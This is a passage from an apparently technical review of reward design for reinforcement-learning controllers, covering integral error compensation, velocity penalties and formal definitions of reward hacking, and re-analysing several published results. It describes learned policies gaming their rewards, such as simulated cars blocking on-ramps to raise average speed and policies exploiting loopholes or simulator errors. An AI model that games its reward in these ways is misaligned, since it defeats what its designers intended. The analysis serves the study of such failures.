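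A penalty in the reward also has no effect once training is over. If the real car differs from the simulated one, the finished policy has no accumulated error to use for correction. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, put the integral of the error in the controller for this reason. They attribute lasting errors to an imperfectly approximated policy and finite training times, and argue that reward design alone cannot solve the problem.

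Their policy produces two outputs for each input of the plant. The controller adds a running sum of the second output to the first and sends the result to the plant. The sum can then supply the constant part of the control signal, as the integral term does in a PI controller, while the first output makes quick corrections. An extra penalty on both outputs, which fades to zero during training, discourages the policy from using either more than necessary.

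Weber and colleagues tested this with DDPG in two simulations. In one, a power converter had to keep a grid voltage constant while the load changed. In the other, a controller had to make the currents in an electric motor follow changing targets. For each task, they trained 550 policies with the integrator and 550 without it, and compared the best of each with a conventional PI controller. The score in the table is the average square root of the normalised error in steady state, so lower is better.

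| Task | DDPG | DDPG with integrator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor currents | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The abstract gives a reduction of up to 52%, and the text gives more than 38% for the motor. These numbers match the share of the score that remained, so the score actually fell by about 48% and 62%. The error itself fell by more, at least if it was roughly constant, because the score takes a square root.

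The percentages make the motor result look better than it is. The PI controller's score was more than two hundred times lower than that of the best policy with an integrator. With the integrator, the typical motor policy was also slightly worse, and results varied more between training runs. Weber and colleagues had tuned the training settings only on the grid task, and expected better results from tuning them separately for the motor.

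Their reward for both tasks was the negative square root of the error, with no velocity term. So a square-root reward, which made learning fail on the robot arm, doesn't always do so. It doesn't remove steady-state error either, since the policies trained with the same reward but without the integrator kept clear offsets.

The integrated error can also go into the policy's observation. *Steady-State Error Reduction of Reinforcement Learning based Indirect Current Control* (Schindler, Broghammer and colleagues, 2024) does this for motor currents. The tank policy also observed its running sum of errors, but at first ignored it. Weber and colleagues' design gives the policy a working integrator, while a policy that only observes the integrated error must learn to use it for integral action.

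### Whether the reward needs a velocity term

Because of the velocity penalty, the robot arm could get a higher return by stopping short. Engel and Babuška ruled out removing the penalty to fix this. They wrote that a very low or zero weight on velocity slows down learning, but reported no experiment to show it.

In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) tested the question on seven simulated tasks, including swinging up several kinds of pendulum, flying a quadcopter, and moving a robot arm and a humanoid to a target. The reward was a term for the position error minus β times a term for the squared velocity. With β = 0, all seven policies learned to reach the target, brake and stay there. Between 87% and 100% of trials met the success conditions, which included a limit on velocity.

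A learner can still learn to brake from a reward without a velocity term, because an action now changes positions later. If a pendulum reaches the top too fast, it swings past and accumulates position error on the other side. The learner's estimate of future reward accounts for this if the observation includes velocity. Undiscounted ISE, which also has no velocity term, penalises ringing in the second-order response in the same way.

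Heavy discounting weakens this argument. Zhang, Wang and Gao prove that a position reward favours staying at the target by comparing two trajectories that are identical except when one is near the target and the other is away from it. Real alternatives usually differ at other times too, and a response may approach faster and then ring for longer. In the second-order example, zero damping becomes the best choice when the discount rate is 2 or more. The seven tasks, with a γ of 0.99, evidently avoided this problem.

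Large velocity weights hurt performance. At the largest β, two of the pendulum policies never succeeded, and the humanoid's average longest stay at the target dropped from 6.7 seconds to 0.09. Zhang, Wang and Gao note that a policy with a large β can earn a return similar to a successful policy's by moving little and stalling outside the target region. Engel and Babuška's arm behaved in much the same way. Part of the drop in performance came from rare, very fast movements, whose squared velocities produced extreme returns that were hard to estimate. Capping the velocity term restored most of the lost performance in the two tasks where it was tested.

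One case did need a velocity term. A robot arm with seven joints can keep its hand still while its elbow moves, so a reward based only on the hand's position and orientation does not penalize that movement. With no velocity term (β = 0), the joints were slow enough in only 9% of time steps, compared with 76% when the reward also specified a target for each joint. A velocity weight of only 0.001 solved the problem.

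These results contradict Engel and Babuška on whether a velocity term is necessary, at least for tasks of this kind. The evidence on learning speed is less direct. Zhang, Wang and Gao's training curves without a velocity term rise quickly on most tasks, but their algorithm collected about 2.5 million steps of experience from 4,096 parallel simulations before each update. Engel and Babuška's arm had 20,000 steps in total, so a velocity penalty that speeds up learning could make a difference there.

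The results are also weak evidence about small steady-state errors, because the pendulum tasks count any angle within 0.15 radians of the target as successful. The arm's average offset of 0.1416 radians under the quadratic reward would have counted as a success.

### Rewarding the decrease in error

Some designers reward progress instead of penalising the error. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, applied this to a fusion experiment. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and in this machine the plasma is unstable in the vertical direction, so any displacement grows unless a controller corrects it. Their reward is

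r(t) = |Z(t−1)| − |Z(t)|

where Z is the plasma's vertical distance from the target. It is positive when the plasma has moved closer and negative when it has moved away, as it should be.

Without discounting, such a reward is almost blind to the response. Write E(t) for the absolute error at step t. Over a trial of N steps, every error between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum is

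E(0) − E(N)

In the tank example, damping ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 would all score at least 9.9 out of 10 over a 400-second trial, although the overshoot ranges from 44% to none.

With discounting, the terms no longer cancel completely. The return becomes

E(0) − (1−γ)·[E(1) + γE(2) + … + γ^(N−2)·E(N−1)] − γ^(N−1)·E(N)

In a long trial the last term vanishes, leaving a constant minus a multiple of the discounted IAE. The reward for progress is then the absolute-error reward in another form, and has the same bias towards early errors. In a short trial, the discount factor determines how much the final error matters. The tokamak policy trained on trials of up to 500 steps, over which the final error would carry 0.7% of the total weight with γ = 0.99 and 61% with γ = 0.999.

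This learning signal exists only because the formula leaves out a factor of γ. If the reward were |Z(t−1)| − γ|Z(t)|, the terms would cancel again, and the return in a long trial would be E(0) under any policy. Reward terms with this structure, known as potential-based shaping, teach nothing on their own, but they are often added to another reward because they don't change which policy is best.

*Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) uses a one-sided variant that penalises increases in the squared error but does not reward decreases. A controller that held the error constant would incur no penalty from this term, so the reward also includes penalties on the error itself and a bonus that grows as the error shrinks below 0.05.

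Xing and colleagues trained their policy on a simulation reconstructed from one plasma discharge and tested it on another. The target rose to 50 mm, stayed there, and returned to zero within a quarter of a second. They compared the policy with the machine's PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a simplified model of the plant. They also tested the LQR and the learned policy with an added integral of the error.

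| Controller | ITAE (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Settling time | Peak error | Average voltage (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 77 ms | 37.9 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | never | 51.2 mm | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 79 ms | 37.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 10 ms | 36.8 mm | 24.4 V |
| Learned policy with integral | 3.06 | 19 ms | 36.8 mm | 30.3 V |

The learned policy without an integral has the shortest settling time and the lowest voltage, but its ITAE is twice that of the PID controller. In the study, a controller counts as settled once its error has stayed within 5 mm for 20 ms, even if it later leaves the band. The policy's settling time of 10 ms is the earliest this definition allows. Dividing ITAE by the integral of t over the test gives a time-weighted average error of about 4.5 mm for the learned policy and 2.1 mm for PID. An error of 4.5 mm is within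 the settling band, but it increases ITAE for as long as it lasts.

A discounted IAE would give a learner little incentive to remove a small late error like this one. However, the policy also trained on a different discharge and with a fixed target of zero, so the reward is not the only possible cause. With the same reward formula, the integral cut the learned policy's ITAE by 78%, but voltage rose by 24% and peak error stayed at 36.8 mm. The integral also cut ITAE by 90% on the LQR, where the reward played no part.

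## When a shortfall on other criteria counts as reward gaming

Wang and colleagues' simulated car settled 27 cm from its target spacing, although the best policy for its reward had practically no offset. The second-order response that minimises ISE overshoots by 16%, and further training on ISE would not remove the overshoot. Both controllers fall short on something a designer wanted, but only the overshoot results from scoring well on the training criterion. Researchers have proposed several definitions of reward gaming, and they do not all classify such cases the same way.

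### Two rankings that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the reward that the designer wrote, known as the proxy, with a true reward that captures what the designer wanted. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

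J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. A tie on either return does not count. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a household robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and cares about all three equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, so an incomplete reward is sometimes harmless.

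The second proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, earns 1.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though its true reward is lower.

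Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The theorem applies if the policy set contains an open set, which roughly means that all the action probabilities can vary a little independently. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. So do the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which means the result still holds when bad or erratic policies are excluded.

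The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a linear function of how often it visits each state-action pair. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. A policy in an open set can always move a little way in that direction.

Because a finite set of policies has gaps, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ranking any two policies in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. The result doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy is safe, as the attic-only reward shows. Infinite sets that contain no open set, such as the controllers obtained by varying one gain, may or may not allow a safe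 proxy.

### ISE against overshoot

The second-order responses form a set of this last type, with the damping ratio as the only parameter. If ISE is the proxy and overshoot is the designer's criterion, with lower values better for both, the pair is hackable because changing ζ from 0.7 to 0.5 improves ISE by about 5% but raises overshoot from 4.6% to 16.3%. In a more extreme comparison, ISE is lower at ζ = 0.3 than at ζ = 0.9, although overshoot is 37% at ζ = 0.3 and only 0.2% at ζ = 0.9.

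Below ζ = 0.5, more damping lowers both ISE and overshoot. Training that starts from a badly oscillating controller therefore improves both until ζ reaches 0.5, while training that starts from ζ = 0.7 makes overshoot worse as soon as ISE begins to improve. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable pair does not guarantee that hacking will occur.

The definition is easy to apply to overshoot because it requires only two numbers for each controller. The theorem is harder to apply because it assumes that both numbers are sums of single-step rewards, whereas overshoot is a maximum over the whole response. A level of 21 cm raises the tank's overshoot if it is the highest so far, but not if the water has already reached 21.6 cm. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, show that the standard recursion for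 finding optimal policies fails for a maximum because the best action depends on the highest cost so far.

The remedy is to record the running peak as part of the state. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe. For the tank, the stored peak starts at the 20 cm target. At each step the learner pays a penalty of

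max(0, level − stored peak)

and the stored peak then rises to the new level if that is higher. At ζ = 0.5, readings every 10 seconds after the crossing give levels of 20.2, 21.2, 21.6 and 21.5 cm. The penalties are 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0, which add up to the overshoot of 1.6 cm. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum always equals the expected value of the original maximum.

Overshoot is now an ordinary undiscounted return, so the theorem should apply if the levels and voltages are rounded to finitely many values and the trials have limited length. One pair of controllers already shows that ISE and overshoot are hackable. The theorem also implies that, on the full set of stochastic policies that observe the stored peak, no substitute for ISE is safe unless it ranks every policy exactly as the designer would (or ranks none above another). The set of fixed-gain controllers is too small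 for this conclusion, so a better measure could still make that set safe.

Overshoot would also be a bad reward on its own. A pump that stays off never overshoots, and once the level has reached 21.6 cm, it can keep swinging back up to that height for the rest of the trial without further penalty. Nägele and colleagues used a peak as one reward term among others. In a simulated moon landing, penalizing peak speed gave a better trade-off between peak speed and the usual landing reward than penalizing the sum of squared speeds.

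### Comparing with the controller already in use

The theorem implies that almost any reward for a flexible learner is hackable, so we learn little about a particular controller by calling its reward hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that this standard is too restrictive. They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards, and a threshold below which a result counts as hacking, because a result can be mediocre without being hacking.

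They define proxy rewards and hacking relative to a base policy, such as the controller already in use. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The table gives the true returns in three of their simulations, where higher (less negative) is better.

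| Task and proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: average speed instead of commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Insulin dosing: emphasis on insulin cost instead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Pandemic restrictions: political cost omitted | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |

In the traffic simulation, the policy controlled a few autonomous cars among human drivers. It blocked the on-ramps with these cars. Highway traffic then moved freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

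For the tank, suppose the controller in use has ζ = 0.7 and the designer cares about a weighted sum of ISE and overshoot. Training on ISE leads to ζ = 0.5, which improves ISE by about 5% but adds about twelve percentage points of overshoot. This counts as hacking if the added overshoot matters more to the designer than the improvement in ISE. If the controller in use had ζ = 0.4, with 25% overshoot, the same trained controller would be better on both measures, and there would be no hacking. Comparing the trained controller with the one in use is sensible for deciding whether to install the new controller, but less useful for judging the reward, which is the same in both cases.

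The correlation can be very high and still give no protection. In a 400-second step test with ζ = 0.7 and overshoot given about twice that break-even weight, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward at each step is above 0.99, because the large errors at the start dominate both. But the water never rises above 20.5 cm in this test, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen at 21 cm, where the rim might be. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this, since hacking usually involves states that the base policy rarely visits. They penalise the learner for visiting a different mix of states and actions from the base policy.

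Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward with a given correlation to the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. In states that the base policy never visits, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, so their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states the base policy visits. Applied strictly to the tank, the guarantee would exclude any controller that overshoots more than the current one.

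Other recent papers use different thresholds. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the best possible policy. By this definition, ISE would be misspecified for almost any designer who also cares about overshoot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that suboptimal performance need not be harmful, and count a result as detrimental only if it is worse than having no agent. A tank without a controller would not hold its level, so a 16% overshoot would not count as detrimental unless the tank overflowed.

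One can also ignore small disagreements. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a pair of policies only if their true returns differ by more than some amount ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a version for simulators in which both differences must exceed ε. Applied to rewards, that version would miss cases where a tiny gain in score comes with a large loss, which are the ones a designer most wants to avoid. For example, from ζ = 0.7 to ζ = 0.5, ISE improves by 0.057 and overshoot grows by 0.117 of the step. With ε = 0.1, this change would not count because the improvement in ISE is less than ε.

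### Four explanations for the same overshoot

Suppose a learned tank controller overshoots by 16% and the designer is unhappy with it. This could have at least four causes, each with its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The plant forces a trade-off | Search for controllers that overshoot less, whatever their score | All of them are worse on something the designer needs more |
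| The reward omits overshoot | The same search | The designer prefers one of them, but it scores lower |
| The learner failed to optimise its own reward | Search for a controller that scores higher and overshoots less | One exists, and better training moves towards it |
| The simulator is wrong | Run the learned controller and an older one on the real plant, and compute the original reward for both | The learned controller scored higher in simulation but scores lower on the plant |

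With a fixed natural frequency, a faster rise always brings more overshoot. If the water has to reach 20 cm within 48 seconds, the overshoot will be at least 16% whatever the reward. If the designer can wait 66 seconds, a damping ratio of ζ = 0.7 gives 4.6% overshoot and settles sooner, but a learner trained on ISE will not choose it, which makes the extra overshoot a case of reward gaming.

Improvements like this, which barely worsen the trained measure, are to be expected because any smooth measure is nearly flat around its minimum, as ISE is, while a criterion it leaves out may not be flat there. Raising the damping ratio ζ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases ISE by less than half a percent but reduces overshoot from 16.3% to 12.6%. A designer can check for such improvements by making small changes to the trained controller.

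Another common check is whether the shortfall grows with training. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the true return first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Such growth is strong evidence of gaming, but a lack of growth does little to rule out gaming. For example, a run that starts from an oscillating controller reduces overshoot until it reaches ζ = 0.5, and still ends with more overshoot than the designer would have chosen.

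Sometimes performance on the omitted criterion doesn't affect the reward. Zhang, Wang and Gao's robot arm, for example, kept moving its elbow, although holding it still would not have lowered its reward. Policies that earn equal reward can't form a hackable pair, so this was neglect rather than gaming.

Wang and colleagues could tell that their car's learner had failed to optimise its own reward only because they had also computed the optimum. Nobody can compute the optimum for most plants, but restarting the training from a good hand-tuned controller is a partial substitute. If the score then rises above its old value and the shortfall shrinks, the original training was at fault.

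A simulator error can produce very similar behaviour. A simulated pump might jump from 0 to 10 V instantly when the real one can't, and a policy that depends on such jumps would do badly on the real tank. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include exploiting bugs in an environment among their examples of reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats errors in a model of the plant separately, as model exploitation, in which two policies rank in opposite orders on the model and the real plant under the same reward. The distinction matters because a better reward would not correct the pump model.

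A guarantee against model exploitation requires a very accurate simulator. With the tank policy's discount factor of 0.995, a bound in the same paper limits disagreements to 5% of the largest possible return only if the simulator's transition probabilities are within about 0.03 percentage points of the plant's.

### The argument that one criterion invites gaming

The case against training on a single criterion has five premises:

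1. The designer cares about several criteria.
2. The reward measures only one of them.
3. Some controllers within the learner's reach score higher than one the designer would prefer, but do worse on the other criteria.
4. Training finds such a controller.
5. The loss on the other criteria is large enough to matter.

The first two are facts about a particular project, and its records can settle them. The third is almost certain to hold for a flexible learner, at least in the finite environments the theorem covers. For ISE and overshoot, it holds even when the learner can adjust only the damping ratio.

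The fourth is the weakest. Learners often stop at suboptimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition counts pairs of policies that training would probably never reach. They also report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built flawed proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five of them. But a learner that has been harmless so far may not stay harmless, because better optimisation can suddenly make a different kind of behaviour possible.

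The size of the loss depends on the plant and on how much freedom the learner has. If a learner can set only the damping ratio, minimising undiscounted ISE can't raise overshoot above 16.3%. In the traffic simulation, the true return became 25 times worse than under the base policy. Skalse and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can make the true return arbitrarily low. The premises together support the claim that single-criterion training encourages gaming, but not that it always leads to it.

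### Whether this is just bad tuning

A control engineer might object that the controller optimised exactly the criterion it was given. In 1953, Graham and Lathrop published the damping ratio that minimises ISE. Anyone who minimises ISE and gets 16% overshoot has chosen the wrong measure. The word "gaming" also suggests a cunning that neither a PI controller nor a neural network needs to have.

The usual reply to this objection is that "reward gaming" describes a gap between the reward and the designer's intent, not a motive. The formal definitions support this reading. Skalse and colleagues' definition involves only two rankings of policies, so it applies equally to a neural network, a grid search over PID gains and an engineer working from a chart. The objection is right that the mechanism is the same as in ordinary tuning, and the remaining dispute is mostly about the name.

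But this reply makes the classification depend on what the engineer intended, which often goes unrecorded. If the engineer knew about the 16% overshoot and accepted it, there is no gap between the result and the intent. An engineer who never thought about overshoot can decide afterwards that less was wanted. A limit on overshoot written down before training would make the intent clear. Not every mistake in a reward is gaming, either. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that maximising the true reward with its sign reversed also lowers the true return, but such a reward was never a reasonable proxy.

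A separate name for reward gaming is most useful where the search is too large for an engineer to know the result in advance. Textbooks describe the effect of choosing ISE for a second-order loop, but the designers of the traffic reward could not have learned from a textbook that the cars would block the on-ramps.

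## Comparisons of rewards built from different criteria

For a standard second-order loop, a short calculation gives the overshoot that results from minimizing each error measure. Testing whether a learner reaches the same overshoot requires an experiment that changes only the reward and keeps the plant and learning algorithm fixed. Engel and Babuška's experiments with a robot arm and Wang and colleagues' with a simulated car came close to this, and in both cases an absolute-error reward left a smaller offset than a squared-error one. Those rewards all measured error, however. Comparisons between rewards built from different criteria, such as rise time and overshoot, are rarer, and their results are harder to interpret.

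### Three rewards for one PI controller

The most direct comparison comes from Kumar and Detroja (2024), in *Gain Scheduled PI controller design using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated plant obeys, in rounded numbers,

10y″ + 6y′ + y = 1.5u

and a PI controller drives it with

u = Kp·(e + (1/Ti)·∫e dt)

The learner chooses Kp and Ti, where a longer integral time Ti means weaker integral action. It learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Kumar and Detroja trained it separately on three rewards, using 1,000 trials and the same settings for each.

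| Reward (negative sum of) | Kp | Ti | Overshoot | Rise time, to 90% | Settling time | "IAE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time, steady-state error | 4.67 | 15.71 | 36.3% | 2.4 s | 23.7 s | 34.24 |
| Overshoot, IAE | 1.63 | 8.2 | 9.9% | 4.6 s | 17.5 s | 22 |
| Settling time, steady-state error | 2.19 | 8.64 | 18.3% | 3.7 s | 14.8 s | 19.7 |
| None (MATLAB's PID tuner) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 8.9% | 5.4 s | 18.7 s | 16.7 |

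Each of the three learned controllers does best on the criterion that comes first in its reward. The steady-state error terms probably had little effect, because any stable PI loop ends up on target if the trial is long enough. The first and third rewards are therefore close to single criteria. Compared with training on settling time, training on rise time shortened the rise by 1.3 seconds but lengthened settling by 8.9 seconds and increased overshoot by 18 percentage points. For a designer who wanted a loop that settles quickly with little overshoot, this is reward gaming as Skalse and colleagues define it.

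The controller trained on the second reward, which measured overshoot and integral absolute error (IAE), had a higher IAE than the controller trained on settling time, whose reward had no IAE term. It also had higher overshoot and IAE than the controller produced by MATLAB's conventional tuner, which Kumar and Detroja adjusted by hand. Reward gaming can't explain these results, because a controller that games its reward would score well on what the reward measures.

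### An error column that is probably ITAE

Part of the puzzle is the first controller's IAE, listed in the last column as 34.24. For a unit step, the signed error of a PI loop integrates to Ti/(1.5·Kp), which is 2.24 for this controller. IAE exceeds this only by twice the area of the overshoot. For IAE to reach 34.24, the output would have to stay at its 36% peak for about 44 seconds, but the loop settles in 24.

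Responses recalculated from the printed gains overshoot less than the printed values. Adding a delay of 0.2 seconds, such as a sampled controller might introduce, brings all four overshoots to within about 0.1 percentage points of the printed ones. In the same calculation, ITAE comes to 34.5, 21.7, 19.4 and 16.4, within 2% of the printed "IAE" in every row. The true IAE values are 3.94, 3.88, 3.64 and 4.00.

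The column therefore almost certainly contains ITAE. MATLAB's controller has less than half the error of the rise-time controller in the printed numbers, but its actual IAE is the worst of the four. All four IAE values are within 10% of each other. Oddly, even after this correction, the controller trained on settling time has a lower IAE than the one trained on IAE.

The ranking by settling time also depends on the tolerance band. The printed values fit a band of 3%, which is not one of the usual choices. With a 2% band, the same calculation gives 24.9 seconds for the rise-time controller, 18.5 for the overshoot controller, 23.2 for the settling-time controller and 19.6 for MATLAB's. The settling-time controller falls from first to third because its error climbs back to 2.3% at about 22 seconds. Lakhani and colleagues left single-point criteria such as settling time out of their reward.

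### Whether the learner found the best gains

The reward for overshoot and IAE adds two quantities with different units, and Kumar and Detroja do not say whether overshoot enters as a percentage (9.9) or a fraction (0.099). They also do not say whether the error term in training was IAE or what appears to be ITAE in the table. The next table gives scores for three of the controllers under all four combinations, where lower is better.

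| Penalty | Trained on overshoot and IAE | Trained on settling time | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed error value, overshoot in percent | 31.9 | 38.0 | 25.6 |
| Printed error value, overshoot as a fraction | 22.1 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Recalculated IAE, overshoot in percent | 13.8 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Recalculated IAE, overshoot as a fraction | 3.98 | 3.82 | 4.09 |

Changing only the unit of overshoot, from percentages to fractions, changes which of the two learned controllers scores better. Overshoot dominates the comparison when it is expressed as a percentage, but as a fraction it has so little effect that the reward measures almost nothing but error.

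Under either reading, the learner missed a better score, since in every row at least one of the other two controllers beats the one trained on this reward. The most likely explanation is that training stopped short of the optimum, though the limits on Kp and Ti, which the paper does not list, may also have ruled out the better gains. Kumar and Detroja report one result per reward and no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between 9.9% and 8.9% overshoot is due to chance.

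The first reward has the opposite weakness, since PPO satisfied it too well. Rise time keeps falling as Kp increases while the loop remains stable, so the reward does almost nothing to limit the gain. The value of 4.67 may depend more on the permitted range, or on when training stopped, than on the plant.

### Switching between the three gain sets

Kumar and Detroja remedied this by using all three controllers in turn. Their PI controller is gain-scheduled, meaning that its gains change with a measured quantity, in this case the size of the error. On the second-order plant, it uses the rise-time gains while the error is at least 0.95 of a unit step, the overshoot gains from there down to 0.1, and the settling-time gains below that. They found the two thresholds by experimenting. They then repeated the training and switching on a model of a steam turbine, where a valve controls shaft speed,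 and compared the result with published tuning rules.

| Plant and controller | "IAE" | Overshoot | Rise time | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order, switched | 16.4 | 8.5% | 3.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Second-order, MATLAB | 16.7 | 8.9% | 5.4 s | 18.7 s |
| Second-order, Skogestad's rule | 16.51 | 12.3% | 4.8 s | 17.5 s |
| Second-order, Shinskey's rule | 39.82 | 52.7% | 2.8 s | 25.2 s |
| Turbine, switched | 46.4 | 16.6% | 5.5 s | 17.5 s |
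| Turbine, MATLAB | 75.02 | 20.6% | 6.8 s | 21.8 s |
| Turbine, Skogestad's rule | 50.9 | 65.9% | 3.2 s | 27.4 s |
| Turbine, Bialkowski's rule | 21.33 | 44% | 3.2 s | 17.5 s |

The switched controller has the best balance on both plants, with the lowest overshoot on each and a settling time that is either the best or tied for the best. But Shinskey's rule gives a faster rise on the first plant, and on the turbine Bialkowski's rule gives a faster rise and less than half the "IAE", so the abstract's claim of superior performance "across all indices" is too strong. Kumar and Detroja point out that Bialkowski's settings hold the valve at its limit for a long time, which is undesirable on real equipment.

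It's harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning. On the second-order plant, the output covers the first 5% of the step in about half a second, after which the rise-time gains are no longer used. Performance depends mostly on the learned gains for the other two phases and on two thresholds that people chose by watching the results. A fair comparison would also give the conventional tuner two thresholds and three gain sets.

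Switching also has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. When Kp drops from 4.67 to 1.63 at an error of 0.95, the controller's output immediately falls by nearly two thirds. At the second threshold, the ratio Kp/Ti rises by 28%, and if the accumulated error carries over, the integral part of the output jumps by the same percentage. The thresholds also suit only one step size. After a target change of 0.5, the error never reaches 0.95, so the rise-time gains are never used unless the controller scales the error to the step. Finally, switching between three stable gain sets can make the loop unstable, which is why Lawrence and colleagues held their gains fixed during each step response.

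### Rewards that keep track of the response

Nagaki's 2015 master's thesis at Delft, *Reward system design for incorporating control performance*, started from a different problem: rise time and overshoot are properties of a whole response, but a learner that acts at every step needs a reward for each step. Nagaki tested whether an ordinary reward on position and velocity could express rise time.

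The plant was a simulated mass with friction that had to move to position zero. Nagaki prepared two sets of 50 example movements, one reaching the target in one second and the other in two. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a reward that would explain the examples, produced a reward for each set. The two rewards looked almost the same, with a single peak at rest on the target, and the policies trained on them both took about one second. When all the reward is at the target, the best policy gets there as fast as it can, regardless of the peak's height.

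Nagaki therefore added information about the response to the observation. For overshoot, the policy also sees the starting position, since a percentage overshoot depends on the size of the step. For rise time it needs a clock as well. A small state machine tracks how far the response has progressed and changes the reward accordingly:

- In "idle" mode, at the start, the policy pays 3 points per step if it moves away from the target and nothing otherwise.
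- In "evaluating" mode, the state machine checks the requirement while the policy pays for its remaining error.
- In "stabilizing" mode, it still pays for its error but earns 3 points for each step it stays there.
- In "penalizing" mode, after a violation, it pays 9 points per step.

When zero overshoot was required, the mass reached the target without passing it from most starting positions, but starts within 0.1 of the target often failed. The mass had to stay within 10% of its starting distance, so for the shortest moves the permitted zone was too narrow for the learner to hit.

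In the rise-time task, the mass had to go from 10% to 90% of the way in 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, and Nagaki reports times of 0.78 and 0.63 seconds from two starting positions. The designer of such a reward has to anticipate closely how the policy could exploit it. Nagaki prohibited backward movement during the evaluation because otherwise the policy could wait just short of 90% until the minimum time had passed. The penalizing mode also had to be permanent. If the policy could leave it, a few extra steps on target at 3 points each could offset a violation penalized at 9 points a step.

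One loophole seems to have remained. The learned policy moved slowly through the first 10% of the movement before accelerating. The reward measured rise time only from that point, so the slow start did not worsen it, and the idle mode did not penalise moving slowly in the right direction. Nagaki called the behaviour strange and suspected that the policy was not optimal, since the slow start also delayed the points for staying on target.

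Like Kumar and Detroja, Nagaki then combined policies trained on separate criteria, without training them further. A larger state machine started the movement with the overshoot policy, switched to the rise-time policy for the timed part, and returned to the overshoot policy near the target. From the one starting position shown, the rise took 0.78 seconds with no overshoot. The switch depends on progress through the response rather than a fixed error threshold, so the rule carries over more easily to steps of other sizes.

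### Four reward shapes and two learners

A wider comparison appears in Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*. They simulated a first-order plant with a varying time constant, then added sensor noise, lost and delayed measurements, and attacks that falsified or froze the signal. The learner adjusted either PID gains or the weights inside a model predictive controller. They tried both PPO and DDPG, each with four performance terms:

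- linear: −α·|e|
- exponential: −(exp(α·|e|) − 1)
- progressive: κ·(previous e² − current e²)
- Lyapunov: κ·(previous V − current V), with V = e² + λI², where I is the accumulated error

The last reward is named after Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability. If such a function always decreases as the system runs, the control loop is stable. Rewarding the controller for decreasing the function encourages stability but does not prove it, and Garcés and colleagues leave stability guarantees to future work.

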